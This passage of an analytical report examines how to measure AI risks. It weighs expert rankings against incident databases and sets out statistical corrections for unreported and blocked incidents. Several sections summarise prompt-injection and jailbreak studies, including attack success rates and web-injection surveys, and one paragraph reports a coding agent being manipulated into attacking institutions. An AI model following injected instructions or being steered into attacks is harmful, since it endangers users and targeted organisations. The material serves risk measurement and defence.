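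Some prompt injections may be in the data under another category. CVE-2026-47644, for example, is described as an "injection" but titled an "Information Disclosure Vulnerability". A labeller limited to one category could reasonably choose sensitive information disclosure, which ranks near the top in both the expert rankings and the incident data. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge a similar overlap between prompt injection and the exposure of a system's hidden instructions, since attackers often do one to achieve the other.

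Companies' rules also affect which flaws become public records. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors on reports from outside security researchers. They found no public reporting channel at 36% of the vendors, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Of the policies that discussed prompt injection, ten accepted reports of it and four excluded them. Of those that discussed jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, three accepted reports and eight did not. OpenAI said it excluded such problems because they are not separate faults it can fix directly. When a company won't accept a report, the researcher has a harder time getting the flaw into a database.

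Attackers may also not be trying very hard. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages, for injections aimed at AI systems. Most were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions meant to guide or repel AI visitors. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these were crude. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though the same text appeared on multiple sites, which suggested that some people were using shared tools.

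In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses. The sites' own operators had placed about 81% of the injections. They also ran 5,200 trials on 13 models. Smaller models given plain text followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time, and compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

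These searches support the view that serious attempts are few, at least on the open web. They would have missed unusually worded injections, and they did not cover emails, private documents or most social media. An attacker targeting a particular company would probably use an email rather than a public page.

There is better evidence that defences work when somebody does attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2%. If every attempt would have worked on an unprotected model, the defences blocked almost 97% of them, and removing the defences would multiply successful attacks by about 31. But some attempts were surely too clumsy to work on any model, so the true share blocked is lower. A determined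 attacker can also keep trying until something works.

The defence explanation therefore has some support, but not from the data it is supposed to explain. Researchers could test it in the same ways as the claim that Y2K repairs were needed. If it is right, the same attacks should succeed much more often with safeguards off, companies' private logs should contain many serious attempts, and weakly protected products should have more successful attacks per user.

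An easier first step would be to relabel the existing records, let each one belong to several categories, and count successful attacks separately from flaws. Lambros and Wilson have published the labels and most of the text, but they replaced the original CVE numbers with internal ones, so other researchers can't easily look up which flaws attackers exploited.

The experts could still be right to rank prompt injection first. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes it as a problem that no one solves once and for all. If protection depends on constant work, the underlying risk could be very high even while few attacks succeed. That is a good reason for a high ranking, whether or not the data also put prompt injection first.

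### What 272 experts expect by 2030

A much larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society, not only security practitioners, about AI risks of every kind. It used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds.

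For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments would add no new AI safeguards ("business as usual") and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

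Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic efforts it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. It was at least 5% for all 24. Some of the largest reductions were among the risks that started highest:

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
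|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics means companies or countries racing to build AI and releasing unsafe systems as a result.

"Business as usual" keeps today's safeguards in place, so the first column is an estimate of future residual risk. The gap between the columns is the experts' guess at what extra safeguards would prevent. Neither column is an estimate of the underlying risk, because nobody asked the experts what would happen without existing safeguards.

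These numbers summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, as Saeri and colleagues explain in a footnote to the paper. MIT's summary for the public, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, makes them sound measured by saying that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the numbers. The risks overlap and could share causes, so it is not valid to treat them as independent and calculate an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe from 18 risks at 10% each (1 − 0.9^18).

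The definition of catastrophe also covers very different outcomes. A loss of $100 billion is much more likely than a million deaths, and experts who gave the same probability may have been imagining different events. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. During testing, the researchers raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but they didn't raise the upper limit of the level below.

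### How often, how bad and when

The Delphi survey and an incident log could both be accurate and still produce different rankings, because a log counts past events, while the experts were estimating the severity of future ones.

Suppose that 10,000 AI-assisted scams are logged each year and cost their victims an average of $5,000 each, for a total of $50 million. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid that would cost $10 billion. The expected loss from grid attacks is $200 million a year, four times the loss from scams. Scams would still rank first in the log every year, and there is an 82% chance that the log would contain no grid attacks after ten years. The log is therefore useful for allocating police officers to fraud cases, but not for deciding how much to spend on protecting the grid.

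Expert rankings can also differ because the experts were asked different questions. OWASP's practitioners put misinformation 13th out of 20, but the Delphi panel put false or misleading information 5th out of 24 by severity. OWASP asked about security risks in software, and a false answer from a chatbot isn't a typical security flaw. The Delphi survey covers harm to society, whether or not a security flaw caused it. The low ranking from OWASP's practitioners is therefore weak evidence that experts in general underestimate misinformation.

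A third comparison uses lists of risks instead of votes. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected the risks that developers mention in the documentation of AI models on Hugging Face. They compared these with 967 risks that researchers had described in published frameworks, and with 869 incidents in the AIID. The table shows the share of each collection that falls into five of their seven categories:

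| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Discrimination and toxicity account for 44% of the problems developers mention and 27% of the incidents. Failures of the system itself account for 37% of the problems mentioned and 24% of the incidents. Developers write mainly about problems they can see when they test a model, such as biased output or a limit on the length of text it can handle. They rarely mention fraud, which depends on what other people do with the model.

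Rao and colleagues think researchers are right to give socioeconomic harm a larger share of their attention than it has in the log, because slow harms seldom make the news. They think researchers neglect malicious use and misinformation, which have a larger share of the log. Both readings are reasonable, but they treat a gap as foresight when the researchers' share is higher and as an oversight when it is lower. Misinformation could equally be overrepresented in the log. Piao and colleagues suspect that it is, because people who spread misinformation want attention and journalists like to cover it, while companies often fix technical flaws quietly.

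These shares are also a poor measure of what anyone considers important. If researchers divide inequality into ten separate risks and describe fraud as one, inequality takes up more of the list even if nobody ranked it higher. Copying distorts developers' lists. About 96% of the risk sections that Rao and colleagues found were exact duplicates of others. Because the shares in each column must add up to 100%, a wave of deepfake scams could shrink the share of socioeconomic harm in the AIID even if that harm was growing.

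### What distorts expert judgement

Experts know things that no log contains, such as how a new attack works or which safeguards are close to failing. They also make predictable mistakes, and Lambros and Wilson list three that could affect OWASP's vote. People give too much weight to examples that come easily to mind and to whatever they have read about recently, and they stay too close to an earlier answer, in this case last year's list. We can't tell from the vote whether prompt injection is first for a third year because it is still dangerous or because voters are repeating their earlier answer.

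Expert rankings also depend on who takes part. Saeri and colleagues could track the response to 826 of their invitations, and 163 of those people (20%) completed the survey. Other participants volunteered. People who worry about AI risks are probably more likely to accept an invitation and to volunteer. Panel members rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, and the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163 per risk. They may be especially concerned about the risks they study. Someone who has spent ten years studying cyberattacks, for example, knows more about them than most people but may also have chosen the subject because it seemed alarming.

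The question about general concern, which let all the experts choose their top three worries from the full list, gave somewhat different results. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th by general concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's expertise may stand out more, or that people care about something the severity scale left out.

Expertise in a subject also doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, did. Estimates for AI catastrophes by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% in forecasting tournaments but exceeded 10% for most risks in the Delphi survey. Much of this gap may come from the definition, since one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million, so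 comparing the estimates can't show which group is right.

The Delphi method reduces some of these problems. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group, and written reasons can expose a misunderstanding. But when panelists see the group's answers and move towards them, it can be hard to tell whether they have learned something or just don't want to be the outlier. Repeated rounds also can't correct a bias that most of the panel shares.

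Expert opinion isn't independent of the logs either. Practitioners read about incidents in the same sources that supply the databases. Many of the Delphi paper's co-authors also served on its panel, and one co-author, Sean McGregor, started the AIID. If a burst of news about deepfakes raises both the incident count and the experts' concern, the two agree partly because they share a source.

### How to combine votes and counts

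OWASP's project leaders dealt with the disagreement by blending the two rankings, giving three-quarters of the weight to the experts and one quarter to the data. Lambros and Wilson put the experts' ranks and the estimated incident rates on a common scale, combined them using these weights and sorted the results. They repeated this 16,000 times with values drawn at random from the plausible ranges, to see how much each risk's rank varied.

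A simpler version with ranks alone shows how it works:

- Prompt injection: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75
- Misinformation: 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 2 = 10.25

A lower score means a worse risk, so prompt injection stays well ahead. Misinformation would overtake it only if the data had more than about 55% of the weight. But a risk that came third in both rankings would score 3 and rank above prompt injection. Something similar happened with sensitive information disclosure, which came first when Lambros and Wilson blended only the ranks and second in their full method. They report it and prompt injection as joint leaders. The official list, which OWASP (2026) describes as drawing on thousands of real-world incidents, puts prompt injection first and misinformation seventh.

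Lambros and Wilson chose the weights so that the data could move a risk noticeably up or down the list but not overturn the experts' consensus. This is a sensible precaution with such noisy data, but it made the final list bound to resemble the experts' vote, so the resemblance is not evidence that the vote was right.

A single weight for every risk is hard to justify, because the data are much better for some risks than for others. Lambros and Wilson partly allow for this by ignoring the data on three risks for which they could not estimate recall. A more general method gives each source a weight that depends on its likely error:

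weight on data = (1/s_d²) / (1/s_d² + 1/s_e²)

Here s_d is the typical error of the estimate from the data, and s_e is that of the experts' estimate. If the data's error is twice the experts', the data get a fifth of the weight, and if it is half the experts', the data get four-fifths. The log would then get a lot of weight on robotaxi deaths, which are hard to miss, and very little on discrimination by hiring software.

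This formula assumes that experts and logs make independent errors and estimate the same thing. Their shared news sources undermine the first assumption, and successful defences undermine the second. The delivery robots would have 100 collisions per million miles without their emergency brake and have 10 with it. If experts correctly estimated the rate without the brake and a complete log gave the rate with it, weighting the experts three to one would give 77.5, which is wrong with or without the brake.

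Analysts would do better to ask experts two questions: how much harm a risk causes now, and how much it would cause if a particular defence failed. They could compare the first answer with the log, after correcting the log for missing reports, and blend the two if they seem to measure the same thing. They should keep the second answer separate, because the log has no comparable figure. They should collect both answers before showing the experts any incident counts.

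## Can the incidents that nobody reported be estimated?

Researchers can compare an expert's estimate of current harm with an incident log only after correcting the log for missing reports. Epidemiologists, ecologists and economists have worked on such corrections for decades, and AI researchers could borrow their methods. *Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from all of them. A *multiplier* scales up a count using a separate measurement of the share of cases that get recorded. *Bounds* give the range of totals consistent with the evidence when nobody can measure that share well.

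### The overlap between two lists

Ecologists use capture-recapture to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch a week later. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

The same reasoning works for incidents. Suppose database A holds 300 incidents, database B holds 200, and 60 incidents are in both. B therefore holds 20% of A's incidents. If B is just as likely to hold an incident that A missed, B's 200 entries are 20% of all incidents, and there are 1,000 in total. As a formula,

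N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the lists, m is the number of incidents on both, and N is the estimated total. The two databases hold 440 different incidents between them (300 + 200 − 60), so 560 are on neither list. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain by about a fifth either way, giving a range of roughly 800 to 1,200.

The formula assumes that both lists cover the same kind of event in the same place and period, that analysts can tell when two entries describe the same incident, and that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. It also assumes that, for at least one of the lists, every incident has the same chance of being included.

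Health researchers have used the method where these assumptions are at least roughly plausible. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites studies of cancer registries, tuberculosis in Portugal and the number of people with HIV. Human rights researchers have used the method to estimate deaths in armed conflicts, and courts have heard the results as evidence in war crimes trials.

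### Lists built from the same news

AI incident databases violate the independence assumption because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, AIM and the AIID both gather news reports about individual events. Both are therefore likely to include a story from a national newspaper and to miss a harm that no journalist heard about.

Suppose there are 1,000 incidents and the databases again hold 300 and 200, but 120 incidents are in both because the databases rely on the same newspapers. The formula then gives 300 × 200 / 120 = 500, half the true number. An analyst would conclude that only 120 incidents were missing from both databases, when 620 were.

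In general,

estimate = true total × P(B) / P(B | A)

where P(B) is the chance that B holds any given incident and P(B | A) is the chance that it holds one that A also holds. Here these are 20% and 40%, so the estimate is half of what it should be. If the editors of one database deliberately skipped whatever the other already had, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

The estimate can be too low even if the databases share no sources, because some incidents are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 200 conspicuous incidents, such as robotaxi crashes, and each database independently finds 80% of them. There are also 800 quiet ones, such as wrongful rejections by hiring software, and each database finds 5% of those:

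| | Conspicuous | Quiet | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| In database A | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| In database B | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| In both | 128 | 2 | 130 |
| Estimate | 200 | 800 | 308 |

An analyst who pools all the incidents estimates a total of 308 instead of 1,000. Estimating each kind separately gives the right total, but the estimate of 800 quiet incidents depends on only two matches. If there had happened to be one match, the estimate would have been 1,600, and with four it would have been 400.

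### What a third list adds

With three lists, analysts can measure some of the dependence instead of assuming it away. Suppose databases A, B and C hold 600 different incidents between them:

| Where the incident appears | Number |
|---|---|
| Only in A | 200 |
| Only in B | 120 |
| Only in C | 100 |
| In A and B but not C | 60 |
| In A and C but not B | 50 |
| In B and C but not A | 40 |
| In all three | 30 |
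| In none | Unknown |

The incidents in C show how strongly A and B tend to hold the same cases. A common model assumes that this tendency is equally strong among the incidents C missed, which gives

missing = (all three × A only × B only × C only) / (A and B × A and C × B and C)

or 30 × 200 × 120 × 100 / (60 × 50 × 40) = 600. The estimated total is therefore 1,200. Applying the two-list formula to each pair would have given 944, 935 and 786, all lower because each pair overlaps more than chance would produce.

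But the model's own assumption cannot be checked from the lists, because checking it would require knowing how many incidents are on none of them. The assumption may well fail if one event, such as a story reaching the national press, tends to put an incident on all three lists. A third list also cannot help with harms that have no chance of appearing on any list. If rejected job applicants never learn that software was at fault, another collection of news articles will not reveal how many such applicants there are.

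### Deaths in the Mediterranean

Counting migrant deaths at sea poses many of the same problems. The International Organization for Migration's Missing Migrants Project recorded 1,562 fatal incidents on the Central Mediterranean route from 2014 to 2025, with 25,712 people dead or missing. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) estimates how many the project missed.

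The project notes who reported each incident. Zens and Sigman sorted these sources into four lists: the United Nations and other international bodies, governments, charities and the media. International bodies were a source for 72% of the recorded incidents, the media for 30%, charities for 17% and governments for 11%.

These lists are not independent, since journalists often repeat a coastguard's announcement. Zens and Sigman therefore used a model that sorts incidents into hidden groups, each with its own reporting pattern and typical death toll. Two sources may overlap heavily because both record large shipwrecks, and separating large incidents from small ones removes much of that dependence. The model also allows reporting to change over time.

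They estimated between 2,170 and 2,952 fatal incidents and between 31,922 and 41,413 deaths (95% intervals). The project had therefore recorded 53% to 72% of the incidents and 62% to 81% of the deaths. The share of deaths is higher because sources are more likely to report an incident in which many people die. About 35% of the recorded incidents had a single victim, and such incidents are the most likely to go unrecorded.

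The project's staff gathered all four lists, which is a serious limitation. Any incident they never came across is missing from every list. If they had already confirmed an incident through the UN, they may not have noted that a newspaper covered it too. Zens and Sigman assume that the staff's search was close to comprehensive, and they define their result as the number of deaths missing from the project's own records.

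The AIID also has one team collecting several reports on each incident. A researcher could sort those reports by type, such as news articles, court filings and company statements, and fit a similar model. The result would have the same weakness, probably in a worse form. The AIID relies on volunteers, who may stop adding documents once an incident has enough, and most of them never set out to search comprehensively.

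### Do the AI databases publish a usable overlap?

No published study seems to have applied capture-recapture to AI incidents. The closest is Allmendinger and colleagues' work on company disclosures, which required matching records from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. Of their 9,001 incidents, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC combined. The other 6,129 were only in AIM, because the researchers merged any AIM duplicate of an AIID or AIAAIC incident into that incident.

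The paper does not give the number that matters here, which is how many of the 2,872 incidents AIM also held. The estimated total depends almost entirely on it:

| Incidents also in AIM | All AIM incidents | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6,629 | 38,100 |
| 1,000 | 7,129 | 20,500 |
| 2,000 | 8,129 | 11,700 |

The researchers have released their dataset, which may allow somebody to count the overlap, but they did not design their matching for this purpose. They used a language model to group the records and told it to keep two records apart when unsure, because a wrong merge would erase an incident and a missed match would only leave a duplicate. That rule suits a study of disclosures, but in capture-recapture every missed match shrinks the overlap and inflates the estimate. With lists of 300 and 200 incidents, missing 20 of the 60 true matches would raise the estimate from 1,000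 to 1,500.

Matches are more likely to be missed because the two databases date events differently. AIM uses the date the news appeared, while the AIID uses the date of the incident. Except in some later checks, the language model compared two records only if they were dated within 45 days of each other or shared an article link or an AIID number. For harms where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both the start date and the date a database gave, the database's date was a median of 117 days later.

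The lists also cover different things. The researchers checked that each incident found only in AIM involved actual harm, but did not check this for the other two databases, which include near harms and controversies. An AIAAIC controversy that harmed nobody could never match an AIM incident under these rules.

Missed matches and differences in scope make the estimate too high, while shared news sources make it too low. If shared sources were the only problem, the estimate would be a minimum, but with all three problems it could be wrong in either direction.

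Zhang and colleagues show how hard matching is at a larger scale. They used software to group 264,776 news reports about AI risks into incidents. When they let matches chain together, so that A joined C because both matched B, more than 260,000 reports ended up in one group. They then required every report in a group to match every other, which produced 54,386 groups. In a test, this stricter rule split 351 real incidents into 476 groups. Reducing the 54,386 groups by the same ratio gives about 40,000 incidents, although some of these are risks that had not yet caused harm. The databases probably miss many incidents that journalists covered, in addition to any that nobody reported.

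Other comparisons of the databases are no more usable. When Jiao and colleagues assembled their incidents involving children, they discarded the duplicates, which would have shown the overlap between databases, and published only the final count for each source. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found 600 incidents affecting workers in AIM and 57 in the AIID. But the AIM search covered only the United States from January 2023 to August 2024, and 35% of its results were future threats. The AIID search covered every year and left out harms that had not happened. The searches followed rules too different for their results to be used to estimate one total.

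A more promising second list would come from somewhere other than the news, such as insurance claims, hospital records or complaints to a regulator. It would have to cover the same kind of harm as the first list and contain enough detail to match incidents across the two. It would probably work best for injuries and financial losses, which leave paperwork.

### Scaling up from a measured share

If an analyst knows what share of cases a database records, no second list is necessary. The total is the logged count divided by the recorded share:

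N = L / r

If a database holds 50 incidents and these are 2% of all the incidents that occurred, the total is 2,500. The total is the recorded count times a multiplier, 1/r, where r is the fraction of incidents recorded. Here r is 0.02, so the multiplier is 50. The analyst needs a measurement of r that does not come from the database.

Food-poisoning surveillance offers a way to estimate r, the fraction of incidents that are recorded. A patient with *Salmonella* enters the official count only after seeing a doctor, giving a stool sample and testing positive. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveys the public to learn how many people with diarrhoea see a doctor and give a sample. It uses information from laboratories to learn what they test for and how often the tests detect an infection. Suppose 20% of people with *Salmonella* see a doctor, 20% of those give a sample,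 the laboratory tests every sample for *Salmonella*, and the test detects 85% of infections. Then r is 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.85 = 0.034, and each confirmed case represents about 29 infections.

These percentages are illustrative, but the CDC's multiplier for *Salmonella*, published in 2011, was also about 29. For *Listeria*, which puts most of its known victims in hospital, it was about 2. A single multiplier for all food poisoning would have greatly overestimated *Listeria* infections or underestimated *Salmonella* infections. A single multiplier for robotaxi deaths and rejected job applicants would have the same problem.

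The CDC's calculation works because the survey reaches people whether or not they have seen a doctor. An equivalent survey for AI would ask a random sample of the public whether an AI system had harmed them in the past year, and whether they told anyone. This would reveal harms that people noticed but never reported, though not those they never noticed or never linked to AI.

Multipliers also go out of date, because the recorded share can change from year to year. If r falls from 2% to 1%, an analyst who keeps multiplying by 50 will report half the true number and may mistake journalists' loss of interest for an improvement in safety. Reporting changed in the Mediterranean, where Zens and Sigman found that the missing deaths were concentrated between 2014 and 2016.

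### Fraud losses

Fraud is closer to many AI harms, because victims may be ashamed to come forward and the culprit has good reason to hide. US consumers reported losing about $10 billion to fraud in 2023, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) estimated that they actually lost between $23.7 billion and $158.3 billion.

The adjustment relies on victim surveys. An earlier FTC study found that 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Dividing $10 billion by 4.8% would give $208 billion, but people who lose their savings are probably more likely to complain than people who lose $40. The FTC's range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much more likely they are to complain.

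The estimate of total losses depends on whether victims report large losses at the same rate as small ones. Suppose $4 billion of the reported losses came from small frauds and $6 billion from large ones. If victims report 5% of both, the true loss is $200 billion. If they report 5% of the small losses and all of the large ones, it is $80 billion + $6 billion = $86 billion. The surveys are least informative about large losses, because few people in any random sample have suffered one.

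Applying this method to AI-assisted fraud would also require knowing which frauds involved AI. Victims often can't tell whether a caller's voice was artificial, so a survey would measure suspected AI fraud. The FTC's method is better suited to estimating total fraud than the share AI causes.

The FTC was right to publish such a wide range, because a single figure in the middle would have hidden that the top of the range is more than six times the bottom.

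### Human crashes

When researchers compare driverless cars with human drivers, they need to multiply the count of human crashes to allow for those nobody reported. Companies must report many minor crashes of their driverless cars, but two people who scrape bumpers in a car park may exchange phone numbers and never call the police. Comparing raw counts would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are.

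NHTSA has used a telephone survey of households to estimate how many crashes go unreported to the police. Its 2023 report put the share at about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure somebody. The total number of crashes can therefore be estimated by multiplying the reported property-damage crashes by 1 / 0.40 = 2.5 and the reported injury crashes by 1 / 0.68 = 1.47.

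These corrections can reverse a comparison. Suppose the police record 4 property-damage crashes per million miles for human drivers, and a robotaxi company reports 6 for its cars. The robotaxis seem to crash 50% more often. If correcting for unreported crashes raises the human rate to 10 per million miles, the robotaxis crash 40% less often.

For injuries, the correction is smaller. If the police record 2 injury crashes per million miles for humans and the company reports 1, the robotaxis' rate is 50% lower before the correction and 66% lower after it, assuming that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. An earlier NHTSA estimate of 24% would make the difference 62%. The robotaxis have the lower injury crash rate even without the correction, which changes only the size of the difference.

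Waymo raises the human rate in this way when it compares its injury crashes with those of human drivers. The correction is reasonable, but it favours the company, so readers should check how much of the claimed advantage comes from it. National averages may also be wrong for the few cities where robotaxis operate, because police forces differ in which minor crashes they record.

Even the corrected human figure probably leaves out many small bumps, since people forget them or don't think of them as crashes. Jang's approach, which kept only the driverless crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, avoids this problem but relies on a language model's judgement. Another option is to compare only crashes so serious that hardly any go unreported on either side. This requires the weakest assumptions but the most miles of driving, because serious crashes are rare.

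### Bounds when nobody knows the share

For most AI harms, nobody has measured what share of incidents gets recorded. The economist Charles Manski developed a method for drawing conclusions in such cases, called *partial identification*. An analyst works out the answer for every value the missing information could reasonably have, instead of choosing one.

Missing survey answers are the simplest case. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 chatbot users whether a chatbot has harmed them, and 80 of the 800 who reply say yes. Researchers would usually report 10%, which assumes that the 200 people who didn't reply were harmed at the same rate. Without that assumption, the survey shows only that the share is between 8%, if none of the 200 were harmed, and 28%, if all of them were.

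Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, list Manski's bounds among the methods that researchers could apply to incident databases, but do not calculate any. For a count of incidents, the bounds are

L / r_high ≤ N ≤ L / r_low

If a database holds 120 incidents of some kind, and analysts are confident that it records between 5% and 40% of all such incidents, they can estimate the total at between 300 and 2,400. Whatever the recorded share, there were at least 120, provided that every entry is a real and separate incident.

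A range this wide can still help with a decision. Suppose a safeguard would cost $5 million a year and prevent half of these incidents, each of which does $20,000 of damage. It pays for itself if it prevents at least 250 incidents a year, so there must be at least 500 without it. The true number could be above or below 500, since the range is 300 to 2,400. If it were exactly 500, the database would be recording 24% of incidents (120 / 500). The regulator therefore needs to find out only whether the recorded share is above or below 24%, which is much easier than finding its exact value.

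Bounds also show how much a claim about a trend depends on assumptions. Suppose the database holds 180 incidents of this kind the following year, 50% more than before:

| Assumption about the recorded share | Change in the number of incidents |
|---|---|
| It was between 5% and 40% in each year | Between an 81% fall and a 12-fold rise |
| Also, it did not fall | Between an 81% fall and a 50% rise |
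| Also, it did not rise | Between a 50% rise and a 12-fold rise |
| Also, it changed by a factor of at most 1.25 | Between a 20% rise and an 88% rise |

Each of the last three rows adds one assumption to the first. Without any of these assumptions, the data don't show whether the number of incidents rose. An analyst who believes that a new reporting law made recording more complete should use the second row, and one who agrees with Trout and colleagues that under-reporting of AI incidents is growing should use the third. The two analysts can then argue about whether reporting improved, which somebody could investigate, instead of about whose trend line is correct.

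These bounds are only as reliable as the analyst's assumed limits on the share of incidents that the database records. If the database actually records 1% of incidents, there were 12,000 in the first year, five times the supposed maximum. Experts who have never seen an unreported case may be too confident that there are few of them. For some harms, the only defensible lower limit is close to zero, which makes the upper bound on the number of incidents too high to be useful.

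### Blocked attempts stay invisible

All these methods correct only for the recorded share, r. They give the residual risk, as perfect reporting would, but not the blocked share, b.

For the delivery robots, a multiplier of two would correctly turn the 10 logged collisions into 20. If analysts knew only that the log held between 40% and 60% of collisions, they could estimate a total between 17 and 25. Neither method would count the collisions that the emergency brake prevented, and nor would comparing two logs, because a collision that never happened can't appear in any log.

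More data of the same kind would not help. Srivastava and Sah separate the chance that an AI system fails from the chance that a failure causes harm. The latter depends on safeguards such as human review, and measuring it requires a record of harmless failures, most of which incident databases leave out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, warns that "controls that hold are seldom reported" and that its counts can't show how well any control works.

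## Can the attacks that were stopped be counted?

A blocked attack doesn't appear in a log of harms, but it often leaves a trace elsewhere. A bank's security team may have fought it off overnight, an AI company may have banned the account behind it, or a network operator may have dropped the traffic. A good count of these attempts would let analysts estimate the underlying risk directly. But the people who see attempts often don't disclose them, and those who publish figures count very different things.

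### Attacks on large financial firms

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify some questions, including how many financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees had suffered a data breach from an AI-enabled cyberattack in the year to October 2024, and how many in the following year. Among the incident databases, the AIID held only one matching incident for the first year and two for the second, and AIM held only three and four.

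The telecommunications company Verizon had more data. Its annual report on data breaches pools anonymised cases from its own investigators, police forces, forensic firms, insurers and others. Verizon counts an event as an "incident" if it compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and as a "breach" if data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised. The figures don't separate out attacks that used AI, so Mengesha and colleagues assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks on the sector now use it.

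| | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, whole financial sector | 3,336 | 3,809 |
| Breaches, whole financial sector | 927 | 1,300 |
| Breaches as a share of incidents, whole sector | 28% | 34% |
| Breaches at large firms | 117 | 50 |
| Breaches as a share of incidents, large firms | 87% | 96% |
| Breaches at firms of unknown size | 648 | 892 |

In Verizon's data, large banks lose data in nearly all their recorded incidents, while the sector as a whole usually doesn't. It would be odd for the firms with the biggest security budgets to be so much worse at protecting data, and Mengesha and colleagues think the difference reflects which cases reach Verizon. Large firms have to disclose serious breaches, so they investigate them thoroughly and often bring in outside experts. When an attack fails, the firm's own staff probably deal with it and nobody tells Verizon's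 contributors.

If 28% of large firms' incidents had become breaches, as in the sector as a whole, the 117 breaches would imply about 420 incidents in the first year. Verizon recorded about 134. Large firms may differ from small ones, so the gap is only a rough guide to how many incidents could be missing. Even complete reporting of incidents would not give a count of attempts, because a malicious email that a filter deletes compromises nothing and so isn't an incident under Verizon's definition.

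The fall from 117 breaches to 50 at large firms is no more informative. Verizon's contributors change from year to year, and most of the breaches in its data were at firms of unknown size. If all of those firms were large, the totals would be 765 and 942. The change in recorded breaches at large firms could therefore be anything from a 93% fall to an eightfold rise.

Mengesha and colleagues declined to give a trend because they needed the number of attacks, including failed ones, and found no combination of sources that would provide it. They could have measured exposure by the number of large financial firms, which they put at 1,500 to 2,500, but that number hardly changes when attackers become more active. They suggest that the authorities to whom financial firms report might have enough data to do better.

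### What banned accounts reveal

AI companies sometimes see an attack while the attacker is still preparing it. Verizon's 2026 report drew on Anthropic's data about 793 "threat actors" that the company had confirmed were breaking its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the median actor had asked for help with about 15 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and a few had asked for help with 40 or 50. Verizon concluded that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know.

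This is good evidence about what attackers want from AI, but the figure of 793 is a poor guide to how many attackers there are. A company that hires more investigators can catch more attackers even if fewer are using its service.

Counting actors is also different from counting attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into attacking large financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies. A count of actors would presumably include this group once, the same as somebody who asked for help with a single fraudulent email. An attacker can also use several companies' services. On the servers behind one campaign in October 2026, investigators found Claude Code and signs that the attacker had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, so such an attacker could appear in three companies' reports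 or in none.

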